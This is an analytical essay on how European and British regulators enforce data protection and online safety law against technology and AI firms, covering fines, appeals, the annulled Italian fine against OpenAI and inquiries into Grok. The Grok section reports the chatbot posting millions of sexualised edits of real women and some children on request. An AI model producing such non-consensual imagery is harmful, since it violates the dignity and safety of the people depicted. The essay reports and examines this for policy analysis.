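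Annual fine totals depend on a few large cases. noyb criticises the Dutch DPA for imposing only €1.98 million in fines in 2023 on a budget of almost €37 million. In 2024 it fined Uber €290 million, the largest Dutch penalty in *Numbers and Figures* (2026), the law firm CMS's tally of published fines. In 2025 the DPA's total fell back to €1.2 million.

noyb also contrasts the 378 fines that Spain's DPA issued in 2022, a year in which it received 15,128 complaints, with the 3.7 million speeding tickets issued in Spain that year. The difference partly reflects how easy the facts are to establish. A radar gun measures a car's speed in an instant, while a DPA may have to judge whether a company's interest in using data outweighs the rights of its users. noyb's criticism is stronger for simple breaches, such as a company that never answers a person who asks to see their own data. A DPA could process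 those almost as routinely as speeding tickets.

### Whether money explains the record

The ICCL disputes the explanation DPAs often give for slow enforcement, a lack of resources, which would make it a verification constraint. It found that the combined budgets of Europe's DPAs had doubled since 2016, to about a third of a billion euros in 2022, and that Ireland's was among the five largest. Enforcement remained weak. By late 2022, cross-border cases had led to only 28 fines, and 64 percent of the 159 measures in those cases were reprimands. Ireland closed 83 percent of the cross-border complaints it received by "amicable resolution", although 87 percent of those complaints concerned the same eight technology companies. The Board's guidelines advise against such settlements for repeat offenders.

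The ICCL's best evidence comes from the cases that Ireland did finish. The Board overruled six of Ireland's eight cross-border decisions and demanded tougher action. Ireland had already investigated these cases, so a shortage of investigators does not explain why it proposed milder measures than its peers wanted. Sometimes the other DPAs also wanted a wider investigation. In 2022 the Board told Ireland to look into how Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp handle especially sensitive data. The Irish DPA sued, arguing that the Board had exceeded its authority, and lost in January 2025.

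DPA staff describe a different problem. The European Union's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) interviewed 70 of them across all 27 member states between June 2022 and June 2023. DPAs must by law handle every complaint, and many interviewees said this left little time for other work. Some said their DPA could not start its own investigations. Several had trouble hiring lawyers and technicians with the right skills, because companies pay more and civil service competitions tend to attract generalists. Others wanted legal powers they lacked, such as permission to investigate under a concealed identity. In many countries, companies under investigation have no duty to cooperate. Officials have an interest in larger budgets, but the interviewees described specific tasks they had dropped. Most DPAs also told the EDPB (2023) that they had too few resources.

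Recent Irish figures support them in part. According to the Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the Irish DPA had a budget of €29.12 million in 2025, about €1 million more than the year before, and 295 staff at year's end. New cases, which include requests for advice, rose by 45 percent to 16,160. The DPA concluded 11,734, so its backlog grew by more than 4,000. It attributes some of the extra work to people who use AI to write long, complicated complaints. The Irish Examiner's *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI* (2026) reports that about a quarter of the staff deal directly with complaints and that the DPA expects more than 20,000 in 2026. The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission sought €10m budget increase to beef up staff numbers* (2025) reports that the DPA asked for another €10 million a year before the last budget, partly to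 counter what it called an unfair narrative that it was soft on Big Tech.

Both accounts can be true. Extra money may go into answering complaints, which arrive whether or not a DPA has time for them, while the few cases against the largest companies depend on how strict the lead authority chooses to be. Comparing countries does not settle the question. Slovakia's DPA had a budget of €1.7 million in 2022 and the Dutch DPA had €28.3 million, but a fine of €865 costs far less to prepare than a case against Uber. noyb notes that the Dutch budget grew by 62 percent in four years without a significant increase in fines, but its analysis of fines ends in 2023, just before the Uber decision.

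The one-stop-shop also assigns cases to the country where a company has its headquarters, whether or not that country's authority has enough staff. PPC Land's *GDPR enforcement data shows low fine rates across European authorities* reports that Germany's DPAs had the equivalent of 1,094 full-time staff in 2024. Ireland has just over a quarter as many and is the lead authority for most of the largest technology companies. Europe could therefore have enough inspectors in total but too few for these cases, because a jurisdiction rule assigns the cases to one country. In July 2026 the EDPB (2026) announced that other DPAs could make resources available to lead authorities where useful. This would address a shortage of staff, but it would not make a lenient lead authority stricter.

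### What companies have paid

An Irish fine becomes payable only when a court confirms it, and an appeal suspends collection. *Fines*, a table the Irish Data Protection Commission last updated on 20 April 2026, lists €4.038 billion in fines since 2018. The entries marked as collected total €20.1 million, or half a percent of that amount, and €17 million of this came from a single fine against Meta in 2022. Companies and public bodies were appealing fines worth another €4.018 billion.

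The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines* (2026) reports the same pattern but gives misleading figures for individual years. It puts payments for 2020 at less than a tenth of the €785,000 imposed, while the DPA's table lists every fine from that year as collected. The newspaper probably counted payments by the year they arrived.

Irish courts have not yet decided most of the appeals, so the low total does not show that they reject fines. WhatsApp was fined €225 million in August 2021, and in February 2026 the EU's highest court was still ruling on whether the company could challenge the Board's part in that decision. LinkedIn's appeal against a €310 million fine has raised the question of what kind of review Irish law allows in such cases, including whether a company may introduce new evidence. In one large appeal that has moved forward, the Irish High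 Court on 3 June 2026 upheld the DPA's finding that TikTok had unlawfully transferred Europeans' data to China, along with the €530 million fine, as The Next Web's *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok's China data-transfer ban* reports.

Delay weakens a fine even if courts uphold it. If a company can earn 5 percent a year on its money and owes no interest on the fine, paying after five years costs it about 22 percent less than paying at once.

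In Luxembourg's largest case, the country's DPA, the CNPD, fined Amazon €746 million in 2021 over targeted advertising, a record at the time. Luxembourg's Administrative Court annulled the fine on 12 March 2026. The CNPD (2026) reports that the court still confirmed its main findings that Amazon had relied on an invalid legal basis and had not informed people properly. But the EU's Court of Justice had changed its case law after the CNPD's decision, and the CNPD must now examine whether Amazon was at least negligent before it can impose a fine. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) adds that the CNPD had failed to assess proportionality adequately. The same week, a court in Rome annulled Italy's €15 million fine against OpenAI.

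In the Amazon case, the constraint was enforcement. Amazon had a legal duty, and the CNPD had the power to act and proved the breach. The fine failed because the CNPD had not carried out a legal analysis that later case law required, and more technical staff would not have changed that. The CNPD's order had more effect, since Amazon brought its advertising into compliance before the court hearing.

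Clearview AI, an American company, has copied billions of photos from the internet, and police forces use its software to identify people by their faces. It has no known office or assets in the Union, so several DPAs acted against it separately. Privacy International's *Challenge against Clearview AI in Europe* lists fines of €20 million each from France, Italy and Greece in 2022, and another €5.2 million from France in 2023 because Clearview had not obeyed the French order. The Dutch DPA fined it €30.5 million in 2024, bringing the total to €95.7 million. Campaigners and journalists use a figure of roughly €100 million, which seems to include a further Dutch penalty of up to €5.1 million for continued non-compliance, reported by The Paypers, a payments news site.

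Clearview did not appeal in the EU. By April 2025 it had paid nothing, according to *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), an investigation by the Greek newsroom Solomon. The Greek consulate in New York had tried to deliver the penalty notice, but nobody came to receive it. Greece's DPA said it could not start collection because Clearview had no economic activity in Europe, and no treaty obliges American authorities to collect the money. A Greek official told Solomon that the DPA had never expected payment and had wanted to "name and shame" the company.

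More inspectors would not help here either, because the DPAs have already established the breach. A treaty on collecting fines would help, so legislators could remove this constraint on enforcement with a new rule, though not one about AI. Meanwhile, the Dutch DPA has warned organisations in the Netherlands that they face penalties if they use Clearview, and has looked into whether Clearview's directors are personally liable. noyb has filed a criminal complaint in Austria, which could expose Clearview's managers to prosecution if they travel to Europe.

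Headline totals include these unpaid fines. CMS counts about €6.11 billion in fines up to 1 March 2026. Ireland imposed roughly two thirds of that amount and has collected almost none of it. The tally also omits most small fines. It lists 2,685 fines since 2018, while DPAs reported 2,161 to the Board for 2025 alone.

### Results without fines

DPAs have changed AI companies' behavior without issuing fines. In 2024 Meta planned to train its language models on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram. That June, after intensive talks with the Irish DPA, it agreed to pause the plan across the EU. Euronews (2025) calls this an order, but the Cross-Border Data Forum describes an agreement. The Irish DPA used the pause to ask the Board for an opinion on how the GDPR applies to AI models, and the Board adopted one in December. Meta began training in May 2025, after giving users clearer notices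 and a better way to object. It also introduced measures to remove identifying details from the data and filter the model's outputs.

In August 2024 the Irish DPA asked the High Court for an urgent order to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train the chatbot Grok. No lead authority had used this power in an AI case before. X undertook to end the processing permanently, and the case closed in September. The DPA still opened an inquiry in the second quarter of 2025 into X's use of European users' data to train generative AI.

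Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, because the company behind it had not engaged with the GDPR's requirements. The block was still in place in March 2026.

These results suggest that DPAs can be effective without collecting fines. An order to stop delays a product launch immediately, whereas a company can contest a fine for years while it carries on. Orders are less effective once a business depends on the practice. In April 2025 the Irish DPA ordered TikTok to stop sending Europeans' data to China unless it complied with the law within six months. TikTok told the High Court that compliance would mean moving thousands of staff and spending billions of dollars. The court suspended the order that November. In June 2026 it upheld the fine but told the DPA to reconsider the order.

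The Cross-Border Data Forum argues that settlements improve particular practices but create no legal precedent, so other developers learn less about what the law requires than they would from a formal decision.

A DPA also has to check that companies keep their promises. It is much harder to confirm that X has kept particular posts out of its training data, or that Meta's filters work, than to see whether a chatbot is available in Italy, because the evidence is inside the companies' systems. DPAs have the legal power to investigate those systems, but they need people who can understand the evidence. In October 2025, 50 people from 24 countries attended the Board's training course on AI and AI auditing.

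## Italy's annulled fine against OpenAI

OpenAI had no establishment in the European Union when it released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, could act without waiting for a lead authority. The Garante briefly banned the service in 2023 and fined the company €15 million in 2024. In March 2026 a court in Rome annulled the fine without deciding whether OpenAI had broken the law.

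### The data breach and the ban

On 20 March 2023, a software error sent some ChatGPT traffic to the wrong accounts. For nine hours, some users could see the titles of strangers' conversations. The error may also have exposed paying subscribers' names, email addresses and partial card details. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision that imposed the fine, reports that 440 people in Italy were potentially affected.

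The Garante learned of the breach from the press. On 30 March it issued an emergency order that temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. On 11 April it agreed to suspend the ban if OpenAI took nine measures, seven of them by the end of the month. OpenAI had to explain how it trained its models on personal data, let people object, and correct or delete false information about them. It also had to stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training, and to ask users their age. The other two measures were a plan for proper age verification and a campaign in the Italian media, with content the Garante had approved.

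OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had carried out the first seven. The Cross-Border Data Forum slightly overstates the ban's effect when it credits it with a new privacy notice, an opt-out from training and age verification, all within weeks. OpenAI told the Garante that users had been able to opt out since the launch, first by contacting support and from February 2023 through an online form. The ban added a way to object for people who had never used ChatGPT but whose data OpenAI had collected from the web. The age check introduced in April asked only for a date of birth, which a child can make up. OpenAI did not announce a real check, run by the British-based service Yoti, until the end of September.

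For its media campaign, OpenAI arranged a newspaper interview with its chief technology officer and bought space in two newspapers, but it had not agreed the content with the Garante, which objected strongly. Still, OpenAI had changed the product within a month under the threat of staying offline in Italy.

### What the Garante found

The Garante gathered evidence through two written requests for information, in April and October 2023. It brought formal charges on 26 January 2024, received OpenAI's written defence in March and held a hearing in April. In its decision of 2 November 2024, it found five kinds of violation.

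| Violation | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| Not notifying the Garante of the data breach within 72 hours | OpenAI had notified the Irish DPA instead |
| Not identifying a legal basis for training before the launch | The earliest assessment OpenAI could produce was a draft from 24 February 2023 |
| Not informing people properly | The privacy policy of March 2023 was only in English and omitted the use of non-users' data for training |
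| Not protecting minors | Anyone could register without an age check, although the terms required parental permission for users under 18 |
| Not carrying out the media campaign as ordered | OpenAI had launched it without the Garante's agreement |

*Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance* (Chiara, 2025) puts the fine at 1.58 percent of OpenAI's 2023 worldwide turnover. That implies a turnover of about €950 million, so a fine at the 4 percent ceiling would have been about €38 million. The Garante also ordered a new six-month information campaign, using that power for the first time.

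None of these findings required the Garante to examine a model. Under the GDPR, an organisation must be able to demonstrate that it complies, so the Garante only had to ask OpenAI for proof that it had identified a legal basis before the 2022 launch. OpenAI could not supply any. The company mainly disputed the law. It argued that the GDPR began to apply only once Europeans had discovered and used ChatGPT, and that no law required age verification. It also said it had assumed in good faith that the Irish DPA would pass on news of the breach.

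The Garante sent two harder questions to Ireland because it considered the possible violations ongoing. One was whether OpenAI's interest in training its models justified using people's data without consent. The other was whether ChatGPT's false statements about people violated the duty to keep personal data accurate. To answer them, a regulator might have to judge how well OpenAI's filters and corrections work, and the Garante had depended on OpenAI's own account of them. When it asked whether OpenAI used particular techniques to identify personal data in training text, the company referred it to a more general answer about safeguards. The case is therefore good evidence that a data protection authority can check whether a company did its paperwork, but little evidence about whether it can check a technical claim.

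### Why the court annulled the fine

OpenAI incorporated an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, four days after the breach. On 15 February 2024 the Irish DPA recognised the subsidiary as the company's only establishment in the Union, which made Ireland the lead authority. The Garante had brought its charges 20 days earlier.

OpenAI challenged the fine on ten grounds, starting with the Garante's legal authority to decide the case. In its judgment of 18 March 2026, the Court of Rome (Tribunale di Roma, 2026) accepted that the Garante had opened the proceedings lawfully. But the GDPR does not specify what happens when a company acquires a European establishment during a case, so the court turned to a 2019 EDPB opinion. Under that opinion, a DPA must transfer a pending case to the new lead authority unless it has already reached a final decision. The opinion is not binding, but the court treated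 it as an authoritative guide. The Garante had not reached a final decision by 15 February 2024, so it should have sent the whole case to Dublin.

To avoid this result, the Garante had argued that a transfer applied only to continuing violations, and that it could still punish those that ended before Ireland took charge. OpenAI's duty to report the breach, for example, had expired on 23 March 2023. The Garante cited the Board's statement that the problem "mainly" concerns continuing violations.

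The court replied that "mainly" does not mean "only". A company is simply more likely to move during a long violation than during a short one. The court also objected that the Garante's distinction would make judges examine a violation's substance before knowing which authority could rule on it, and might split one case among several authorities. Other data protection authorities investigating OpenAI had already sent their files to Ireland.

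Because OpenAI won on its first ground, the court did not examine the other nine, so it did not decide whether the GDPR applied from the day of the launch, whether OpenAI had committed any of the violations, or whether €15 million was too much. The court also cancelled the information campaign. If the Garante had won, it could have collected the fine, because the court had suspended it in 2025 only on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount.

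### A single regulator, or none

There are good reasons to want one regulator for a company that offers the same product in every member state. OpenAI told the Garante that it had fewer than 400 employees in early 2023 and was answering questions from many DPAs at once. Separate authorities can give a company conflicting instructions or punish it several times for the same conduct. A transfer need not waste the first authority's work, because the Board's opinion allows the new authority to use the evidence already collected. National DPAs also keep their emergency powers, so a lead authority in Dublin would not necessarily have prevented a ban like the one in March 2023.

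These arguments assume that the new lead authority can take over the whole case. In *Establish, Then Escape?*, Christakis and Monga (2026) doubt this. They argue that the court explained why Italy had lost competence but not how Ireland could have gained it over conduct that ended before OpenAI had any establishment there. A lead authority's competence comes from the company's establishment in its country. If OpenAI had no establishment in Ireland at the time, Ireland may be as unable as Italy to punish the conduct, which would leave nobody able to enforce the law.

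The missed breach notification is the clearest example, because the deadline passed the day before OpenAI's Irish subsidiary existed. The Garante's distinction also has some support outside Italy. The Cross-Border Data Forum cites a footnote in a 2024 report by the Board's ChatGPT taskforce, under which DPAs should transfer pending cases about continuing infringements. The footnote does not settle what should happen to cases about completed infringements.

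The court evidently expected the Irish DPA to continue the case, since the opinion it relied on provides for that. OpenAI would also find it awkward to deny Ireland's competence after arguing in Rome that only Ireland had it. But a company cannot give a regulator jurisdiction by conceding it, and an Irish court would still need a basis in the GDPR. Christakis and Monga consider the question unsettled and suggest that the EU's Court of Justice may have to answer it.

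They also worry about other companies. About a dozen European data protection authorities are investigating DeepSeek, which has no establishment in the Union. If it opened one and obtained recognition a month before the first fine, the Roman court's reasoning would end every pending national case. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) calls this a playbook for foreign AI companies. There is little evidence that OpenAI planned this sequence, but another company could now copy it. OpenAI incorporated its Irish subsidiary six days before the Italian ban, and says it was already preparing to do so before the breach.

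In June 2026 the Garante could still appeal to the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest civil court, according to PPC Land. No appeal seems to have been reported since, and Ireland does not appear to have announced a decision on the launch of ChatGPT.

The Irish DPA, the Data Protection Commission (DPC), has concentrated on products that are new or still in development. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), published in September, describes its supervision of AI as voluntary engagement, separate from formal inquiries, in which it tries to influence a product's design before release. Its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026), issued on 4 December, announced that several companies had dropped plans to train models on private messages that AI agents can read. The DPC told the companies, which it did not name, that such training would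 violate the GDPR, and promised further action if necessary. Intervening before release may protect more people than a fine for events in 2022 would, but it leaves open whether anyone can punish a company for how it launched a product.

### Whether speed would have saved the fine

The Garante had evidence that OpenAI had breached a legal duty, but the court held that the Garante no longer had jurisdiction. The constraint was therefore a rule, whereas in the Amazon case it was enforcement. A GDPR amendment allowing a data protection authority to finish a case it lawfully began would have removed the ground on which OpenAI won, though the fine might still have failed on one of the other nine grounds.

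One could reply that capacity is the real problem, because a quicker authority would have finished before the transfer. The Garante had about ten and a half months between the ban and Ireland's recognition of the subsidiary, but took nineteen to reach its decision. By 19 May 2023 it had the privacy policy, OpenAI's account of the breach and the dated draft assessment. It sent its second request for information in October and took more than six months after the hearing to decide.

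Some of that time was hard to avoid. The Garante had given OpenAI until the end of September 2023 to introduce age verification, and it had to let the company defend itself. Eleven weeks passed between the charges and the hearing. But the Garante could have finished in time if it had brought the charges in early autumn 2023 and decided soon after a hearing, so its slowness was part of the cause.

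It is less clear that a shortage of people who understand AI made the Garante slow. In an unrelated case, described in a judgment by the Corte di Cassazione (2026), two people complained to the Garante in May 2021 that a book about their father's criminal case had disclosed their personal data. The publisher received notice of a €2,000 fine 22 months later. One case cannot establish the Garante's usual pace, but this one involved no AI and took longer than the OpenAI investigation. The publisher argued that the Garante had lost its power to impose the fine by missing a one-year deadline for complaints, but the court rejected the argument. Missing that deadline would not have cost the Garante its power to fine OpenAI either.

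The Garante's effective deadline depended partly on OpenAI. The company's Irish subsidiary had existed since March 2023, and if OpenAI had qualified for recognition that summer, even a decision within ten months would have come too late. More staff would help a DPA only if it could finish before the company settled in another member state, whereas a rule letting it complete the case would help however long the case took. The law is therefore the more important constraint here, although a faster Garante might have kept its fine without any legal change.

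## Grok's sexualised images in Britain and the European Union

Grok is the chatbot of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owned the social network X. It has a public account on X that can alter photos on request. From late December 2025, users asked it to undress real women and children in photos, put them in bikinis or place them in sexual poses. Grok posted the results publicly, so nobody needed an inspector to discover what it was doing. British and European regulators opened four inquiries in about seven weeks, but none appears to have ended in a decision by early December 2026.

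### Counting the images

The requests multiplied after 31 December, when Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, report that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. Their newspaper, the New York Times, used two AI models to find sexualised images of women in these posts and checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, drew a random sample. Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, examined a slightly earlier period for the research group AI Forensics.

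| Study | Images examined | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 525,000 | 1–7 January | At least 41 percent were sexualised images of women, or 1.8 million of the 4.4 million |
| CCDH | 20,000 | 29 December–8 January | 65 percent were sexualised, or about 3 million in total |
| AI Forensics | 20,000 | 25 December–1 January | 53 percent showed people in minimal attire |

The CCDH's figure for children rests on far fewer images: it found 101 sexualised images of children, about 0.5 percent of its sample. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the group extrapolated to a total of 4.6 million images, which gives about 23,000 images of children. Sampling error gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, even if the CCDH judged every age correctly.

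These totals count sexualised images, not crimes. The CCDH classed an image as sexualised if, for example, it showed someone in swimwear. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that the CCDH saw neither the prompts nor the original photos, so it could not tell who had consented.

X limited image generation to paying users on 8 January. On 14 January it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. A day later, 29 of the CCDH's 101 images of children were still public, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research*. The restrictions did not cover Grok's own app and website, which still let people make sexual content in private. The three estimates exclude this content because the researchers could count only what Grok had posted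 on X.

### The chatbots that British law leaves out

Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom (2026), opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January under the Online Safety Act 2023, but not into xAI. Ofcom (2026) explained on 3 February that the Act broadly covers services on which users share content with each other, search services, and services that publish pornography. The Act does not cover a chatbot if people can interact only with the chatbot, it does not search several websites or databases for its answers, and it cannot generate pornography.

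Much of what a chatbot generates falls outside the Act, even when the chatbot itself is covered. Suppose a man asks Grok to undress a colleague in a photo. If Grok posts the picture on X, other users can see it, so X must assess and reduce the risk of such images and take them down quickly. If the standalone app shows the picture only to him, the Act's only requirement is an age check, which applies if the picture is pornographic. Ofcom could therefore investigate X for the spread of the images, but not standalone Grok for creating them. It was still considering a case against xAI over age checks.

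Rei-Anderson (2026) argues in *Grokking the Online Safety Act* that the word "loophole" understates the problem. Parliament wrote the Act to limit the spread of harmful content. The Act's main duties apply to content that another user may encounter, and platforms have to assess how easily, quickly and widely content can spread. A chatbot that makes an illegal image for one person does not spread anything, so adding chatbots to the list of regulated services would achieve little unless Parliament also rewrote the duties. Rei-Anderson also warns that rules that go too far might require a company to monitor private conversations, or a site that hosts thousands of downloadable models to examine each one.

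Ofcom's lack of power over standalone Grok was a rule constraint, but another British regulator already had jurisdiction over the same conduct. On 3 February, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection authority, opened its own investigation into whether X and xAI used personal data lawfully and built in adequate safeguards. Computing's *How many regulators does it take to tackle deepfake pornography?* explains that a company processes personal data when its model makes a picture of a real person, whether or not anyone shares the result.

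### New offences and powers

Sharing an intimate image of someone without their consent was already a crime in Britain, even if the image was made with AI. Since 6 February, creating or asking for such an image has also been a crime. The man with the standalone app now commits an offence, but the change gave Ofcom no new power over the company that supplies the app.

Parliament went further in the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which became law on 29 April. According to Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety*, platforms will have to take down intimate images within 48 hours, and individuals can be criminally liable for failures. The government's *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet* says the 48 hours start when an image is reported, so the duty helps only people who know that an image of them exists.

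The Act also criminalises making, adapting or supplying a nudification tool, meaning software that generates fake intimate images of a person. In February, Computing said the planned offence would cover tools "specifically designed or adapted" for that purpose, which would fit a website that sells fake nude pictures better than a general-purpose chatbot.

The government relied on a separate power to extend the Online Safety Act to chatbots like Grok. Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026) records the minister Sarah Jones telling the House of Commons on 14 April that these chatbots would have to remove illegal intimate images proactively or face enforcement by Ofcom. But the power has no effect until ministers use it, and Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws*, written after the bill passed, says the government is still expected to make the extension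 through secondary legislation.

On 16 November the government also laid new Ofcom codes before Parliament. Murray (2026), in *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice*, says the codes recommend hash matching, which compares content with a database of known child abuse images. Hash matching cannot recognise an image a chatbot has just made, so the codes also recommend technology that detects previously unidentified child abuse images. This technology matters more for a case like Grok's.

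### X's reports on its own risks

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) places extra duties on very large online platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. Article 34 requires them to diligently assess the risks that their design and functioning create or aggravate, and Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks. Both duties apply before any harm occurs, and X was subject to them when Grok began generating images that undressed people.

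X has produced three annual reports on its risks. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of them mentioned or assessed Grok as a potential risk, although X had integrated it into the platform. She argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, and that X should have assessed it in either case. The European Commission, which enforces the DSA against very large platforms, has not yet decided whether she is right.

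A company that writes its own risk report chooses what the report covers. If it leaves out a service, a regulator has no rating to dispute. It can also define a risk so narrowly that the definition excludes the serious cases. X's reports treated the protection of minors mostly as a question of age checks and children's access to the platform, and neither has much to do with an adult who makes a sexualised picture of a child.

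The company also assesses its own safeguards. In one report, X called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area", yet classed its spread as a low risk because it considered its controls sufficient. That rating is reliable only if the controls work. A frank report also obliges the company to act and, like a bias test under American liability law, creates evidence against it. Vergnolle is a little loose in describing the CCDH's 23,000 images as child sexual abuse material, since the group could not establish with its method that each was illegal, but this does not affect her finding about the reports.

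Anyone reading X's reports could have seen, without access to Grok's code, that they left Grok out, although Vergnolle had the advantage of writing after the scandal, when it was obvious what to look for. Other weaknesses were harder to see from outside. She cites press coverage of internal documents according to which Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, which readers could not have learned from X's reports.

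The Commission can reject a company's assessment of itself. In November 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok had not adequately assessed how its feed draws users into harmful sequences of videos (Isola, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, 2026). A company can fail the duty even if it lists the right risk. In a preliminary finding published on 3 December, the Commission objected that Meta had identified the risk of scam advertisements but that this risk had stayed largely unchanged over the company's first four annual reports (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

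### Eleven months of investigation

The CCDH dates the start of Grok's image feature to 29 December 2025. Regulators reacted quickly. Ofcom contacted X within a week and opened its case after two weeks. The Irish DPA, the slowest of the four regulators, took seven weeks to open one.

| Regulator | Opened in 2026 | What it is investigating | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | 12 January | X's duties on illegal content | Open, narrowed in October |
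| European Commission | 26 January | X's duties under the DSA | Open |
| ICO | 3 February | Use of personal data by X and xAI | No decision announced |
| Irish DPA | 17 February | Use of personal data by X through Grok | No decision announced |

More than eleven months after the harm began, Ofcom has published the most about its progress. In a 14 October update to its case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), Ofcom reported that accounts without a completed age check had been able, under specific conditions, to see pornography on X, and that X had fixed this immediately. Ofcom had since set aside its assessment of X's duties to protect children from harmful content, without making findings on them, to concentrate on illegal content. It was still gathering evidence and had not issued a provisional decision, to which X would have the right to respond. It promised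 another update before the end of the year.

A lack of staff or access does not easily explain the delay. Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, told MPs on 20 October that Ofcom had 450 people working on online safety, according to the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). It can send companies legally binding demands for information, and did so the week after it opened the case. Ofcom's *Transparency notice* announced that its researchers would use their own accounts to test X, and Grok on X, in February and March.

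Part of the difficulty is what Ofcom has to prove. The Act requires a "suitable and sufficient" risk assessment and proportionate systems, not the prevention of every illegal image. Millions of public images show that something went wrong, but Ofcom also has to establish what X knew, what it did and whether that was enough. Cheshire said that Ofcom needs codes of practice before it can measure a company's response, and it had spent a year and a half writing them. Woodhouse (2026), in *The Online Safety Act*, expects the Act to be fully implemented only by the middle of 2027. Better methods for judging a platform's safeguards and a more specific duty would both help.

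Cheshire counts X among the companies that Ofcom has already persuaded to change. X restricted Grok two days after the investigation opened, though several other governments were also pressing it. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) mentions a Reuters investigation that found Grok still producing sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented. X's early promise is therefore poor evidence that the problem is over.

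The Irish case might answer part of the question sooner. The Data Protection Commission (2026) is examining, among other things, whether X carried out the impact assessment that the GDPR requires. As in Italy's case against OpenAI, the regulator can check whether the assessment exists without examining the model. However, the Irish inquiry covers only Grok within X, while the British one also covers xAI. X's 2024 promise to the Irish regulator to stop using certain posts to train Grok did not address the images Grok makes.

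The Commission's investigation covers X's handling of the images and, according to RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images* (2026), the use of Grok in the systems that recommend posts. The Commission opened its Meta case in April 2024 and took more than two and a half years to reach preliminary findings on scam advertisements. At the same pace, preliminary findings about Grok would arrive around September 2028. The Grok case may move faster because the harm is so clear, but Vergnolle also points to heavy pressure from the American government to scale back enforcement of the DSA. If the Commission established a breach and then held back because of that pressure, the constraint would be enforcement.

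### Whether Europe needed a new ban

While the investigations continued, the EU banned nudification tools through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to its AI Act. The ban applies from 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Nobody may sell, supply or use an AI system that produces realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent (Faisal, *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*, 2026). Under a second clause, providers may not put an AI system on the market unless it has adequate technical safeguards against child sexual abuse material (Kitson, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026).

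Vergnolle doubts that new provisions are the best response when regulators have not vigorously enforced the existing ones. The DSA already required X to assess and reduce its risks, and the GDPR already applied to pictures of identifiable people. The ban carries a maximum fine of €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, but X already faced fines of up to 6 percent under the DSA. If the Commission cannot finish a case about images of children, where illegality is least in doubt, another prohibition may only add to its unfinished cases.

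X's record on nudification tools before the scandal supports her. Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*, describes how the research organisation AlgorithmWatch tried to track accounts that advertise these tools. The DSA entitles qualifying researchers to data from very large platforms. AlgorithmWatch applied to X in June 2025, but X replied that the project had not shown a connection to the risks the DSA covers. Apple's and Google's app stores gave access fairly easily. The Commission enforced the DSA against X at the end of 2025, fining it €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers data. Marsh calls the fine a positive but hesitant step after long-running violations.

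The case for the ban is strongest for services other than X. Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI 'nudifier' apps takes effect after McNamara-led push* makes clear that Michael McNamara, the Irish member of the European Parliament who led the work on the ban, was targeting the applications that generate the images, which the DSA reaches only indirectly. A small website that undresses people in uploaded photos is not a very large platform, so it has no duty to write a risk report. The GDPR applies to it, but a DPA has to work out how general principles apply to its use of data. The ban puts a specific duty on whoever supplies the tool, before a victim has to find the image and complain. Rei-Anderson found that Britain's Online Safety Act lacked this kind of rule, which applies when a system generates an image and not only when someone spreads it.

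The ban could also make some violations easier to prove. To show that X broke Article 35, the Commission has to judge whether X's measures were reasonable, proportionate and effective. An investigator could test a nudification site by uploading a photo of an adult volunteer and checking whether the site digitally undresses the person without asking for evidence of consent. If a general-purpose chatbot refuses most such requests but not all, the investigator would still have to decide whether its safeguards are adequate. The Commission's guidelines on the ban are still in draft, and Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that a consultation on them runs until 8 January 2027.

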